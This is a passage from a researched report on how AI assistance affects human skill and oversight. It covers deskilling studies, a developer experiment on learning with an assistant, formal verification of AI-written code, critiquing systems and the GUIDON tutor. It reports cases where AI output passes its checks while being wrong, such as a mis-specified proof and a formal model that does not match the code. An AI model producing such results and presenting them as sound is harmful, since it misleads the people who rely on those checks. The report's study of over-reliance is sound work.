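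Later studies have not reproduced the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. Neither group showed a significant lasting change once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors.

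Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect fades once the AI has gone. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill. The studies may also differ because the Norwegian measure ignores the smallest growths, which tired or careless doctors might miss first. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. The Norwegian results do not rule out a moderate decline. After the AI's removal, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds (95 per cent interval 0.76 to 1.12), before any adjustment for differences between patients. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside this range, but much of its own interval overlaps with it.

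Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the AI was introduced. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over those three years, which could conceal a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. For now, that study's finding is a warning that needs a better test, such as a trial that randomly assigns doctors to work with or without the AI and records how long they look.

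### From the clinic and the audit to the design office

These results would apply to engineers only if the aid took over the same part of the work. The colonoscopy system searches for growths, a skill the doctor needs when the system is unavailable. A conventional structural program does the arithmetic and leaves the engineer to decide what to model, so the skill most at risk is sensing whether a number is reasonable. An AI assistant that also chose the model and its supports would be closer to the colonoscopy system, and closer still to the audit software that guides its users through the job.

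The skill itself would have to be similar. Endoscopists must sustain their attention while searching a moving image, whereas a structural engineer can put a drawing aside and return to it the next day. The Polish result may therefore have little bearing on design offices, particularly if inattention caused it. Margondai and colleagues cite research on airline pilots in which automation left hand-flying skills largely intact but weakened the ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Checking a structural model resembles that kind of diagnosis, and also resembles an auditor's task of listing the risks in a client's business. On this point, the studies of auditors, although less rigorous, are more relevant to engineers than those of endoscopists.

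How often people practise also matters. An endoscopist who works without AI on alternate days still gets plenty of unaided practice, while an engineer may go years without analysing a frame by hand, so the loss of skill could be greater in engineering than anything seen in Poland or Norway. But an engineer who rarely works without the program also needs less of the skill, perhaps only enough to recognise a bad result.

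None of these studies measured that narrower ability, because they tested whether people could do the job alone and did not plant wrong advice to see who would catch it. An engineer who can no longer design a slab by hand might still notice that a model specifies half the reinforcement the slab needs. A test for engineers should therefore include both unaided design and finished analyses that contain errors. It should use difficult cases as well as routine ones, given what happened in the two audit firms, and record how long each person spends on them. An office about to introduce an AI assistant could give its staff this test beforehand and again a few years later, ideally alongside a similar office that had not yet adopted one.

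## Software developers learning with an AI assistant

Dowling and colleagues could not separate the effect of an audit firm's software from the effect of the firm itself. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, avoided this problem by giving an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of 52 software developers. All 52 were learning material they had never used, so the experiment concerns failure to acquire a skill rather than deskilling.

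### An hour with an unfamiliar library

The developers were learning Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming in Python. An asynchronous program does other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a database, so the programmer has to keep track of several jobs at once.

The developers had 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions, some starter code and web search. Half also had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which had access to their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible.

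Afterwards, all the developers took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions tested debugging (finding and diagnosing errors), reading code, and understanding the concepts behind Trio. The researchers did not test code writing because a developer can easily correct syntax errors with a web search.

Developers who had used the assistant scored about 50 per cent on average, and the others about 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). If scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen developer without the assistant would outscore a randomly chosen one with it about 70 per cent of the time. With so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain, and a rough 95 per cent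 interval runs from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

Developers with the assistant took about 23 minutes and those without it about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The true saving may be larger, because 4 of the 26 developers without the assistant ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished. The saving also depends on what slows people down. In a pilot with 20 people, the group with AI was significantly faster, but some people without it struggled with Python syntax. The researchers added syntax hints for the main study. In the pilot, too, the group with AI did much worse on the quiz.

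The gap in scores was largest for debugging, smaller for concepts and smallest for reading code. This comparison is weaker evidence than the overall result, because Shen and Tamkin did not plan it in advance and there were only a few questions of each type. They attribute the pattern to the number of errors people met while working. The median developer ran into three errors without AI and only one with it. A typical Trio error is to call a function without the word "await", so that Python sets the function up but never runs it. Finding out why nothing happened teaches a developer how Trio schedules its work, and developers who receive correct code don't have to do this. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it, because the researchers did not vary the number of errors.

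Debugging is the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. But the experiment does not measure the rate of over-reliance, because the researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice. Answering quiz questions about errors is also easier than noticing an error in code that seems to work.

The early pilots also suggest that telling people not to use AI is not enough to ensure an unaided test. In the first pilot, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers solved the problem only by moving to another recruitment platform where they could record people's screens.

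### Good and bad ways to use the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted most of the developers with the assistant into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | Developers | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
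| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 developers in the first three groups averaged 69 per cent, about the same as the developers who had no assistant. The other 12 averaged 33 per cent. These results could suggest that the assistant does no harm to people who use it thoughtfully, and the paper's abstract says that the three better patterns "preserve learning outcomes".

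The experiment randomly assigned who had the assistant, but the developers chose how to use it, so the results do not show that their way of using it caused their scores. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able, and might have scored 80 per cent without any AI. A fair comparison would need similar developers from the group without the assistant, but nobody can identify them because they had no assistant to use. The developers who kept asking for help with debugging were the slowest and scored lowest, but they may have asked because they were already lost.

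Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the comparison does not establish a causal link. The comparison is still a reasonable source of hypotheses, but the hypothesis that retyping the assistant's code helps developers learn already looks unpromising. Developers who typed the code out by hand took longer than those who pasted it and scored about the same.

A researcher could test the better patterns by assigning them at random or by building them into the software. *AI Cosmos* (2026) tested a system designed for learning, whose users gained 0.56 standard deviations more than learners with a plain assistant (95 per cent interval 0.10 to 1.05). The study compared AI systems only with each other, so it shows that design affects learning, but not whether people learn as much with the better design as they would without AI.

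### From one session to a career

Two days after the paper appeared, Goedecke noted in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber. The experiment does not support "slower", since the group with the assistant finished slightly sooner. It does show that access to the assistant reduced what people had learned by the end of a single session.

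The study cannot show whether the difference lasts. A developer who kept using Trio every day would eventually run into its errors, with or without AI, and might catch up within weeks. The participants also had less reason to learn than most employees, because they received a flat fee of $150 and would probably never need Trio again.

The design also removed one way AI might help people learn. In early pilots with five tasks, people with the assistant completed more tasks and so encountered more concepts. Shen and Tamkin cut the number to two so that both groups would encounter the same concepts. This was right for their purpose, but a developer at work who finishes early may start something new, and so learn a little about more things.

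The long-term effect could be worse. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Such agents plan and carry out whole tasks, so developers need to take part even less than with a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin therefore expect agents to harm learning more, though they did not test any.

InfoQ (2026) quotes the writer Tom Smykowski, who argued that the experiment measures how AI affects learning new things rather than how it affects programmers in general. He is right, but developers have to learn new things throughout their careers, and newcomers have to learn nearly everything. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, yet more than half had at least seven years' coding experience, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

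InfoQ also cites a contrary finding that one form of AI use "might not hinder, and could potentially aid" students' performance. But better performance does not always mean more learning. The management accountants, for example, did better with a knowledge system only until the researchers took it away.

Longer studies provide weaker evidence about cause. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that cohorts of users practised in different styles, a pattern consistent with AI-assisted practice. Its own tests do not establish that AI caused the differences. It relies on Shen and Tamkin's experiment for that step, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other. A lack of research attention may be part of the problem. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling.

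Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute of technology three times in about six months. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left or joined between surveys. Each time, participants worked on the same four mathematical problems, using ChatGPT if they wished. The problems ranged from finding 20 per cent of 150 to maximising a profit under constraints.

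| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Right answers, all four problems | 75.0% | 76.1% | 72.3% |
| Right answers, hardest problem | 50.0% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| Thought their answer to the hardest problem was right | 63.6% | 81.3% | 93.8% |

Performance barely changed while confidence rose a great deal, which would be worrying in people who have to check an AI's work. But the researchers asked only people who had used ChatGPT on the problem about their confidence, whereas the accuracy figures include everyone who answered, so the last two rows describe partly different people. The study also had no comparison group and no unaided test, so it cannot show whether anyone's own ability rose or fell. At most it suggests that regular users of AI may become surer of their answers without getting more of them right.

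### Where senior engineers come from

Companies that let AI write their code generally want a person to review it. A reviewer must notice when code is wrong and work out why. Developers have traditionally learned to do this early on, by writing simple programs and fixing their own mistakes. If an assistant writes the simple programs, junior developers make fewer mistakes to learn from. When today's senior engineers retire, their replacements may be unable to review the AI's code.

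Bainbridge worried that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents. It also cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Today's reviewers may therefore be checking less than their employers suppose.

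A company has only a weak incentive to prevent a shortage. Training a junior developer takes senior staff's time now, while the benefit comes years later and may go to a competitor that hires the developer away. Each company can hope to hire developers trained by others, but this fails if they all do it. Newcomers can also learn outside companies, for example through Google Summer of Code, which pays them to work on open-source software with a mentor. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) argues that generative AI is disrupting this route as well, and that mentors matter more as a result.

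Shen and Tamkin's experiment supports the claim that people learn to debug by writing code, at least over an hour. Nobody can test the rest of the argument yet, because assistants that write whole programs have existed for only a few years and training a senior engineer takes much longer. The prediction also assumes that employers won't change how they train people. They could have junior developers write some code unaided, or plant bugs in AI-written code and ask them to find and explain each one. The experiment found only a small gap in code reading between people who used the assistant and people who didn't, which suggests that people already get some useful practice from reading what the assistant writes.

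Developers might instead learn different skills at a higher level. Few programmers can read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, and hardly anyone minds. Developers who work with AI might likewise become better at describing what they want, dividing a large job into parts and testing the results. People can evidently learn some of this quickly. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), 15 professional developers wrote better instructions for an AI after an hour with an automated tutor, though the study did not compare the tutor with any other teaching.

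AI assistants are only partly comparable to compilers. A compiler translates an exact program by fixed rules, so programmers rarely need to check its output. An AI assistant works from a request in ordinary language, which may be ambiguous, so someone has to check that it built the right thing. Shen and Tamkin's results also count against the idea that developers automatically gain higher-level knowledge when the assistant handles the details. Their quiz left out syntax, the detail developers could most easily do without, and people who had used the assistant still scored lower on concepts.

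### Proofs in place of reading

If machines could check AI-written code, the supply of human reviewers would matter less. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. In formal verification, a proof shows step by step that a program has a stated property, and a small program called a proof checker tests every step. A nonsensical proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again.

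Until recently, such proofs required too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

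The project began with fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether any crash it. A proof can cover every possible input, not only the ones a test tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 test programs would end normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A human reviewer could not give that assurance by reading the code.

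The proofs are too long for anyone to read. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, puts them at 180 million lines, and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts them at a billion. The checker makes reading them unnecessary, but somebody still has to read the statement that Claude proved and decide whether it is the one that matters. For example, a library that turned every photograph upside down without crashing would satisfy these proofs. The guarantee also holds only for a model of a particular kind of chip running Linux, so it depends on that model being accurate.

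In MacLeod's terms, a proof is an excellent form of verification but no substitute for validation. Even if the Hartford designers had proved that their program solved its equations correctly, the proof would not have shown that the top bars lacked braces.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe two ways in which a valid proof can mislead. They work for a verification company, which has an interest in showing that the work still takes experts, but their examples are concrete. First, a proof may be about a model that does not match the code. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used data store, and received essentially the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. The model passed every check but had little to do with the actual program. Anthropic's project reduced this risk by proving properties of the compiled code itself.

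The other problem is that the stated property may not be the intended one. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI had to translate a mathematical claim into formal language. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. This is false, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ, or 45. The AI's translation specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The checker would be right to accept the proof, so a person would have to notice that the assumption could never hold.

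Choosing which property to verify also takes knowledge. To verify a queue that several parts of a program share, someone must first decide whether items have to leave in the order they arrived and whether the computer might run out of memory. Wayne (2026), who teaches formal methods, adds in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that some properties cannot be expressed in TLA+, a popular language for such work.

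"Does not crash" is an easy property to choose for a proof because nearly every program should have it. Properties specific to one product are harder to choose, and the people choosing them need to know how such programs fail, which developers have mostly learned by debugging. Proofs could therefore let a company employ far fewer people to read code, but it would still depend on a few who understand the software well.

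## Advice that comes after the user's own answer

A critiquing system, or critic, points out possible errors in an answer the user has already worked out. A spelling checker is a simple example, since it can find mistakes in a letter even though it cannot write one. By contrast, a developer who asks an assistant for finished code sees its answer before she has one of her own.

Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, and Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, describe how more capable critics work:

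1. The program receives a description of the problem and the user's solution, either complete or step by step as the user produces it.
2. It checks the solution. A comparative critic solves the problem itself and looks for differences, while an analytical critic tests the user's solution against rules.
3. It decides whether each discrepancy is serious enough to justify an interruption.
4. It puts the objection into words, usually with a reason.
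5. The user corrects the work or overrules the program.

Without the third step, a comparative critic would object to every sound solution that differed from its own. Two engineers may support the same roof in different ways that are both safe. An analytical critic avoids this problem and does not need to be able to solve the case. Irandoust mentions HYDRA, a critic for kitchen designers that helped both amateurs and professionals with only 24 rules.

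### The user as a filter

In 1985, David Woods of the Westinghouse research centre criticised the more usual design. In *Cognitive Technologies*, he described an imaginary computer consultant that closely resembles SACON. The program asks questions, the user fetches the data, the program gives a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. Woods argued that the human had become a data gatherer and then a filter for the machine's poor solutions.

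Woods doubted that such a user has the authority to override the program. She is responsible for the outcome, but if she overrules the program and is wrong, the consequences for her may be worse than if she had followed it. She may therefore accept all its advice, or protect herself by finding reasons to reject all of it, and in either case her check no longer separates right advice from wrong.

Filtering also takes expertise, and Woods asked how anyone would develop or keep that expertise while a program did the work. He quoted a description of a chip layout program that left five wires unconnected. The engineer who had to finish the job didn't know why the program had placed anything where it did, and so had to rethink the whole problem.

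Woods looked for an alternative in studies of advisers who helped computer users at a university. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for some facts, thought about them and announced a solution, often to a slightly different problem from the user's. In the better sessions, the adviser and user worked out together what the problem was. Woods named critiquing as one way to build a program that advises this way.

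He was less keen on having the user solve the whole problem and then compare answers with the machine. He called this redundant, because the user and the machine do the same work when they could contribute different things. A critic that examines the user's steps can contribute something the user did not.

### Identifying antibodies in blood

Before a transfusion, laboratory technologists look for antibodies in the patient's blood that would attack the donor's red cells. They mix the patient's serum with test cells that carry known markers, called antigens, and work out which antibodies are present from the pattern of reactions. If a cell with a particular antigen does not react, the patient probably lacks the antibody to it. But several antibodies can be present at once, and a weak one may not react when it should, so routine rules can give wrong answers.

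A group at Ohio State University built a critic for this work called AIDA, the Antibody Identification Assistant. According to Irandoust, it checks for steps done wrongly, steps left out and an incomplete procedure, for example when a technologist has not used independent evidence to rule out the remaining antibodies. It also checks whether the answer explains all the reactions and whether it is plausible. For example, AIDA would flag an answer of anti-E alone in an Rh-negative patient, because that very rarely occurs.

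In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who used the critic with a control group without decision support. Across four cases, the group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005).

That experiment does not show that a critic is better than other kinds of aid, but an earlier pilot study compared two kinds directly. In *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020) gave 32 certified technologists one of two versions of the program. (The study dates from the 1990s, but the journal posted it online in 2020.) One version completed parts of the analysis when asked, and the other criticised technologists as they did the analysis themselves. Technologists using the first version made 29 per cent more errors than those using the second.

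Irandoust reports that this difference arose on a case the program's knowledge did not properly cover. On cases the program could handle, the two versions led to similar error rates. A laboratory that tried both versions only on routine cases would therefore have had no reason to prefer the critic. The pilot is only indirect evidence against programs like SACON, because completing subtasks on request differs from giving a full answer.

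### Why an incomplete critic may do less harm

An engineer who would get 60 of 100 jobs right alone could do worse with an adviser than with a critic if all the jobs lie outside the program's knowledge. If the adviser gives a wrong answer to all 100 and she accepts 40 of these answers, close to the rate in the first Berlin experiment of 2012, she gets 36 right, assuming she solves the other 60 jobs as well as usual. A critic with no relevant rule raises no objection, so she gets her usual 60. Even if the critic wrongly objects to 15 of her right answers and she changes five of them to wrong ones, she still gets 55.

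The critic does less harm here because it does not have to solve every job. By the time it flags a problem, the engineer has also examined the evidence and can use it to judge the criticism. Its rules are largely independent, so a gap in one leaves the others useful. A critic like AIDA can still detect a skipped step when it lacks the knowledge to diagnose the case, which may be why technologists who used it made fewer errors on the difficult case in the pilot study.

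Irandoust describes a study that supports this use of partial knowledge. Reviewers commented on general practitioners' records and asked for missing information. The doctors answered 64 per cent of the requests, and the reviewers then left 74 per cent of their comments unchanged. But these reviewers were people, who can probably work around gaps in a record better than a program can.

An incomplete critic is also dangerous because the user may take the lack of a warning for approval. Among people in the 2008 Berlin study who had never seen the aid miss a fault, most overlooked the first one it failed to report. A critic for structural models should therefore list what it has checked, so that an engineer knows whether "no errors found" covers the bracing or only the stresses.

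The user must also be able to give a first answer. A graduate who has no idea which analysis to choose can give a critic little to review. Silverman and Wenig distinguish experts who overlook something they know from people who never knew it, and recommend teaching the second group on the spot.

### A critic for roof designers

The US Army Corps of Engineers tried this approach in building design. *The Support Environment for Design and Review (SEDAR)* (Fu and East, 1996) describes a critic for flat and low-slope roofs, built into a drawing program. When a designer picked an object such as a chimney, SEDAR marked the areas where it must not go. After the designer placed the object, the program checked it against the design rules and displayed any violation on the drawing. The designer could also ask for a review of a finished part of the roof.

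Six architects tried the SEDAR prototype, but only two had enough roofing experience for Fu and East to count their errors. Each designed one roof with the critic off and another with it on. SEDAR flagged 14 of one designer's 15 errors and 7 of the other's 8. The first designer also made 15 errors with the critic off, so SEDAR's benefit was catching mistakes before the drawings went to reviewers. Two designers are too few to show how well it would work in an office.

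The error SEDAR missed in the second designer's work was a poorly placed air-handling unit near a roof drain. The placement satisfied the relevant rule, which set only a minimum standard. An engineer who relied on such a critic to judge a design's quality would be expecting too much of it.

The architects generally found the criticism helpful but complained about its timing. As soon as they put mechanical equipment on the roof, SEDAR reported that there was no access hatch, although they intended to add one later. The checks after each object also slowed the program so much that the architects became impatient.

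Advice given only on request can also come too late. In a study that Irandoust cites, designers often consulted a critic only after they had built so much on a poor decision that changing it was too expensive. A sensible compromise, which she reports from another project, is to interrupt when later choices are likely to depend on the doubtful one. By that standard, a critic should flag an assumed brace immediately and leave a missing hatch until the review.

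### Making people think before they accept advice

Most AI assistants give answers, and an office may have no critic for its kind of work, but it can still change how and when people see the answers. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions because they force the user to think before going on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

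Tests of cognitive forcing with AI advice largely go back to Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). They found that it reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes the method as withholding information or requiring users to commit to a judgement before they see the recommendation. These measures differ in how much they demand:

- **An initial answer** makes the user do at least some of the work, and gives her something to compare with the advice.
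- **A delay** gives her time to think, but she can spend it waiting.
- **A display of uncertainty** tells her when to be careful, but does not make her do anything.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, report that displays of uncertainty affect how much people rely on advice, but that language models have trouble producing reliable uncertainty estimates. Woods saw a related fault in expert systems, whose likelihood scores often only ranked the diagnoses. Users treated the scores as measurements on a scale and could read too much into the gap between 0.8 and 0.4.

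Later results on cognitive forcing are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. Forcing may therefore work least well for the people who need it most, since Ibrahim and colleagues note that this group is also more likely to over-rely on AI.

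Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested asking users questions about an AI's plan instead of asking for their own answer first. In writing tasks, 214 participants reviewed the AI's proposed steps and the draft it produced. Some identified the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse.

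The question about assumptions resembles MacLeod's reflective questions for structural models. It would also be reasonable to ask it about an AI-written analysis plan, although the experiment involved only writing.

Making advice optional may not be enough to protect people's own judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. This happened whether the advice was optional or appeared automatically. Paying people for accuracy made them seek advice less, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without the AI. An office that asks for a first answer should therefore accept "I don't know" and record it before showing the advice.

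### What answering first costs

People tend to dislike the measures that help them. Ghosh and colleagues report that users in the 2021 experiment often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. In their own experiment, people found the "what if" question more helpful, although the question about assumptions worked better. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which prompts to deliberate reduced over-reliance but received worse ratings. A supplier that chooses features by customer satisfaction may therefore remove the ones that prevent errors.

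Another drawback is that people become attached to their first answer. They typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer, even when averaging the two would be more accurate. An engineer following this pattern who estimated a shear force at 900 kilonewtons, then saw a correct figure of 1,700, would settle on about 1,170. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the odds of switching to the AI's answer were about 42 per cent lower for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right.

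Answering first may therefore replace some over-reliance with under-reliance, which is a poor exchange when the aid is usually right. As the earlier calculation showed, a user who rejects a tenth of the right advice from an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time can spoil more jobs than she corrects. When an engineer and the aid disagree, the office can limit this damage by checking which answer is wrong instead of letting the engineer choose one.

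The largest drawback is probably the extra time, especially for a firm that bought the program to save time. Suppose that analysing a frame by hand takes two hours and checking the program's result takes 20 minutes. Checking 100 results would take about 33 hours, and solving every frame by hand first would add at least 200 more. Few firms would accept that. Solving only ten of the frames first would bring the total to about 53 hours, and making a ten-minute rough estimate before opening each result would bring it to about 50.

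The rough estimates would protect every job against large errors such as the one at Sleipner, so a firm mainly worried about errors should prefer them. The ten full solutions would protect fewer jobs but give more practice in the whole analysis, which might suit a firm mainly worried about skill.

### Fewer errors now, or skill that lasts

Answering first plausibly preserves skill, because Bainbridge argues that people lose skill when an aid takes over the work that maintains it, and a critic leaves that work with the user. But the antibody experiments measured misdiagnosis while technologists had the program, and Ghosh and colleagues measured over-reliance during the writing tasks. Neither group reports testing people months later without the aid. Their results support a claim about errors at the time, so the case for lasting skill still rests on Bainbridge's reasoning.

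That reasoning could fail if people stop taking the first answer seriously. Just as people who use a spelling checker may stop looking for their own mistakes, a technologist who knows that AIDA will catch skipped steps may become less careful, and she would then be practising careless work.

A firm could use answer-first designs to watch for deskilling because they record engineers' unaided answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses such a design to study reliance, recording each person's initial decision and then how often they switch when the AI disagrees. If a firm kept the initial answers for a year and compared them with the correct ones, it could see whether its engineers were getting worse. A decline might reflect less effort rather than less skill, so the firm would also need to give an occasional test with no advice afterward.

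## Turning a working expert system into a teacher: GUIDON and INSOLVE

An expert system contains knowledge that an expert spent months or years putting into rules, so using the same rules to teach is appealing. Engineers who learned SACON's 170 rules, for example, might then be able to judge its advice. In *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, William Clancey tried this with MYCIN, the Stanford medical program whose inference engine SACON used. MYCIN had about 450 rules by then.

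MYCIN could already explain its questions and conclusions, but Clancey thought this was an inefficient way to learn, because a student would have to ask exhaustive questions to discover all the program's reasoning, and MYCIN kept no record of what the student knew. He therefore built a tutoring program, GUIDON, which was running by early 1979.

### Teaching by cases

In a GUIDON session, the student plays a consultant physician. The program outlines a patient's case, and the student asks for further facts and then names the organisms that might be causing the infection. GUIDON compares the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's for the same patient. The cases came from a library of more than 100 that physicians had approved.

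MYCIN solves the case before the session begins and passes GUIDON a solution trace, a tree of the goals it pursued and the rules it tried. In a given case, many of the rules never come up, hundreds fail because some condition is false, and about a fifth typically contribute to a conclusion. For every rule that MYCIN tried, GUIDON works out what had to be settled first and, if the rule failed, which conditions were false. The student can therefore take up topics in a different order from MYCIN and still get relevant help.

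GUIDON also models the student's knowledge as a part of MYCIN's. Each time the student learns a fact about the patient, GUIDON runs the rules forward to determine what MYCIN would conclude from the same evidence. It then estimates whether the student has drawn that conclusion, based on the difficulty of the rule and the student's year of training and earlier answers.

In one session, the patient had meningitis and serious burns, and the student suggested three organisms, including Pseudomonas. MYCIN's rules linked Pseudomonas to the burns, a low white blood count, and an infection caught in hospital. But the blood count and the hospital infection also pointed to E. coli and Klebsiella, which the student had not mentioned. GUIDON inferred that the student had probably considered only the burns. It asked which facts suggested the two missing organisms and offered a list of choices, all taken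 from rules MYCIN had applied, so that a wrong choice would reveal a misunderstanding. The student chose the blood count and the hospital infection, but also the absence of signs of tuberculosis, and GUIDON explained what that absence was evidence for instead.

About 200 teaching rules, which contained no medical knowledge, controlled what GUIDON said. Under one rule, GUIDON suggested working on the last unsettled condition of a useful medical rule when a student asked for help. Another rated how interesting a medical rule was by how much it would change the current conclusion, from 0.05 if the conclusion would stay insignificant to 0.90 if the rule would strongly contradict an earlier belief. Clancey developed the teaching rules by running cases and correcting GUIDON whenever it made an inappropriate remark.

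### The same tutor with SACON's rules

The teaching rules were separate from the medical ones, so Clancey could replace the medicine with another subject. In *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, Clancey (1986) reports doing this with SACON in about an hour, spent mostly on handling differences in how the rules were written.

In the published excerpt, GUIDON told a student that a floor section was planar, modelled in two dimensions and built as a continuum, then asked what this implied about its shape. The student asked for help and received four choices: a beam (certainty 0.52), a stiffened skin (0.62), not a shell (0.95), or a plate, "with certainty (1.0)". The student correctly chose the plate. But SACON marks all its conclusions as definite, so anyone who had noticed this could have picked the right answer without knowing what a plate is.

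The excerpt is good evidence that the teaching rules were general, but not that an engineer would learn structural analysis from them. The question in it is about a definition, and an engineer who has to check SACON's advice needs to know more than definitions, such as why a highly stressed metal part calls for a different analysis.

### What the tetracycline rule leaves out

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* explains why rules that were good enough to treat patients were poor teaching material. His main example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. A student can memorise this rule quickly and apply it correctly for years.

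The rule does not include the reason for it, which is that tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN did not need this information, because the reasoning is the same for every child. But a doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule. If tetracycline is the only drug available and the infection may kill the child, the doctor should accept the discoloured teeth.

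A student also cannot learn from the rule when to think of it. With a four-year-old patient, the rule against tetracycline becomes relevant when the doctor is choosing a treatment and considering reasons not to give each drug, rather than at the start of the consultation. The patient's age is one such reason, and pregnancy is another. MYCIN had no explicit record that these reasons belong together, or of the plan that brings them to mind at the right moment.

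Physicians had written explanatory notes for some rules, such as a paragraph for the rule about burns on how bacteria colonise a wound over the first five days. GUIDON could print these notes but not reason with them.

SACON has the same gap. An engineer could learn from one of its rules that a relative stress above 0.7 indicates nonlinear behaviour without learning what happens inside the metal. The engineer would then have no way to tell which materials or loads the rule does not fit.

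Clancey describes a real case in which a form of meningitis usually caught in California's San Joaquin Valley appeared in San Francisco Bay Area patients who had not been to the valley, because unusual winds had carried the organism to them. Someone who knew only the rule about travel would have dismissed the diagnosis, but someone who knew how the disease spreads could have worked out what had happened. A person overseeing an expert system most needs this kind of knowledge, because these are the cases in which the system gives bad advice.

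GUIDON once rejected a reasonable answer. A student suggested the organism Neisseria because the patient was 34. MYCIN had a rule linking Neisseria to patients between 15 and 55, but could not yet apply it because it had not settled some of the rule's other conditions, so GUIDON told the student that the patient's age was not evidence for Neisseria. The student had thought of a likely cause early, as physicians do, while MYCIN worked down from infection to meningitis to bacteria. A less confident student might have accepted the correction and given up a sound idea.

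### NEOMYCIN: strategy, causes and facts kept apart

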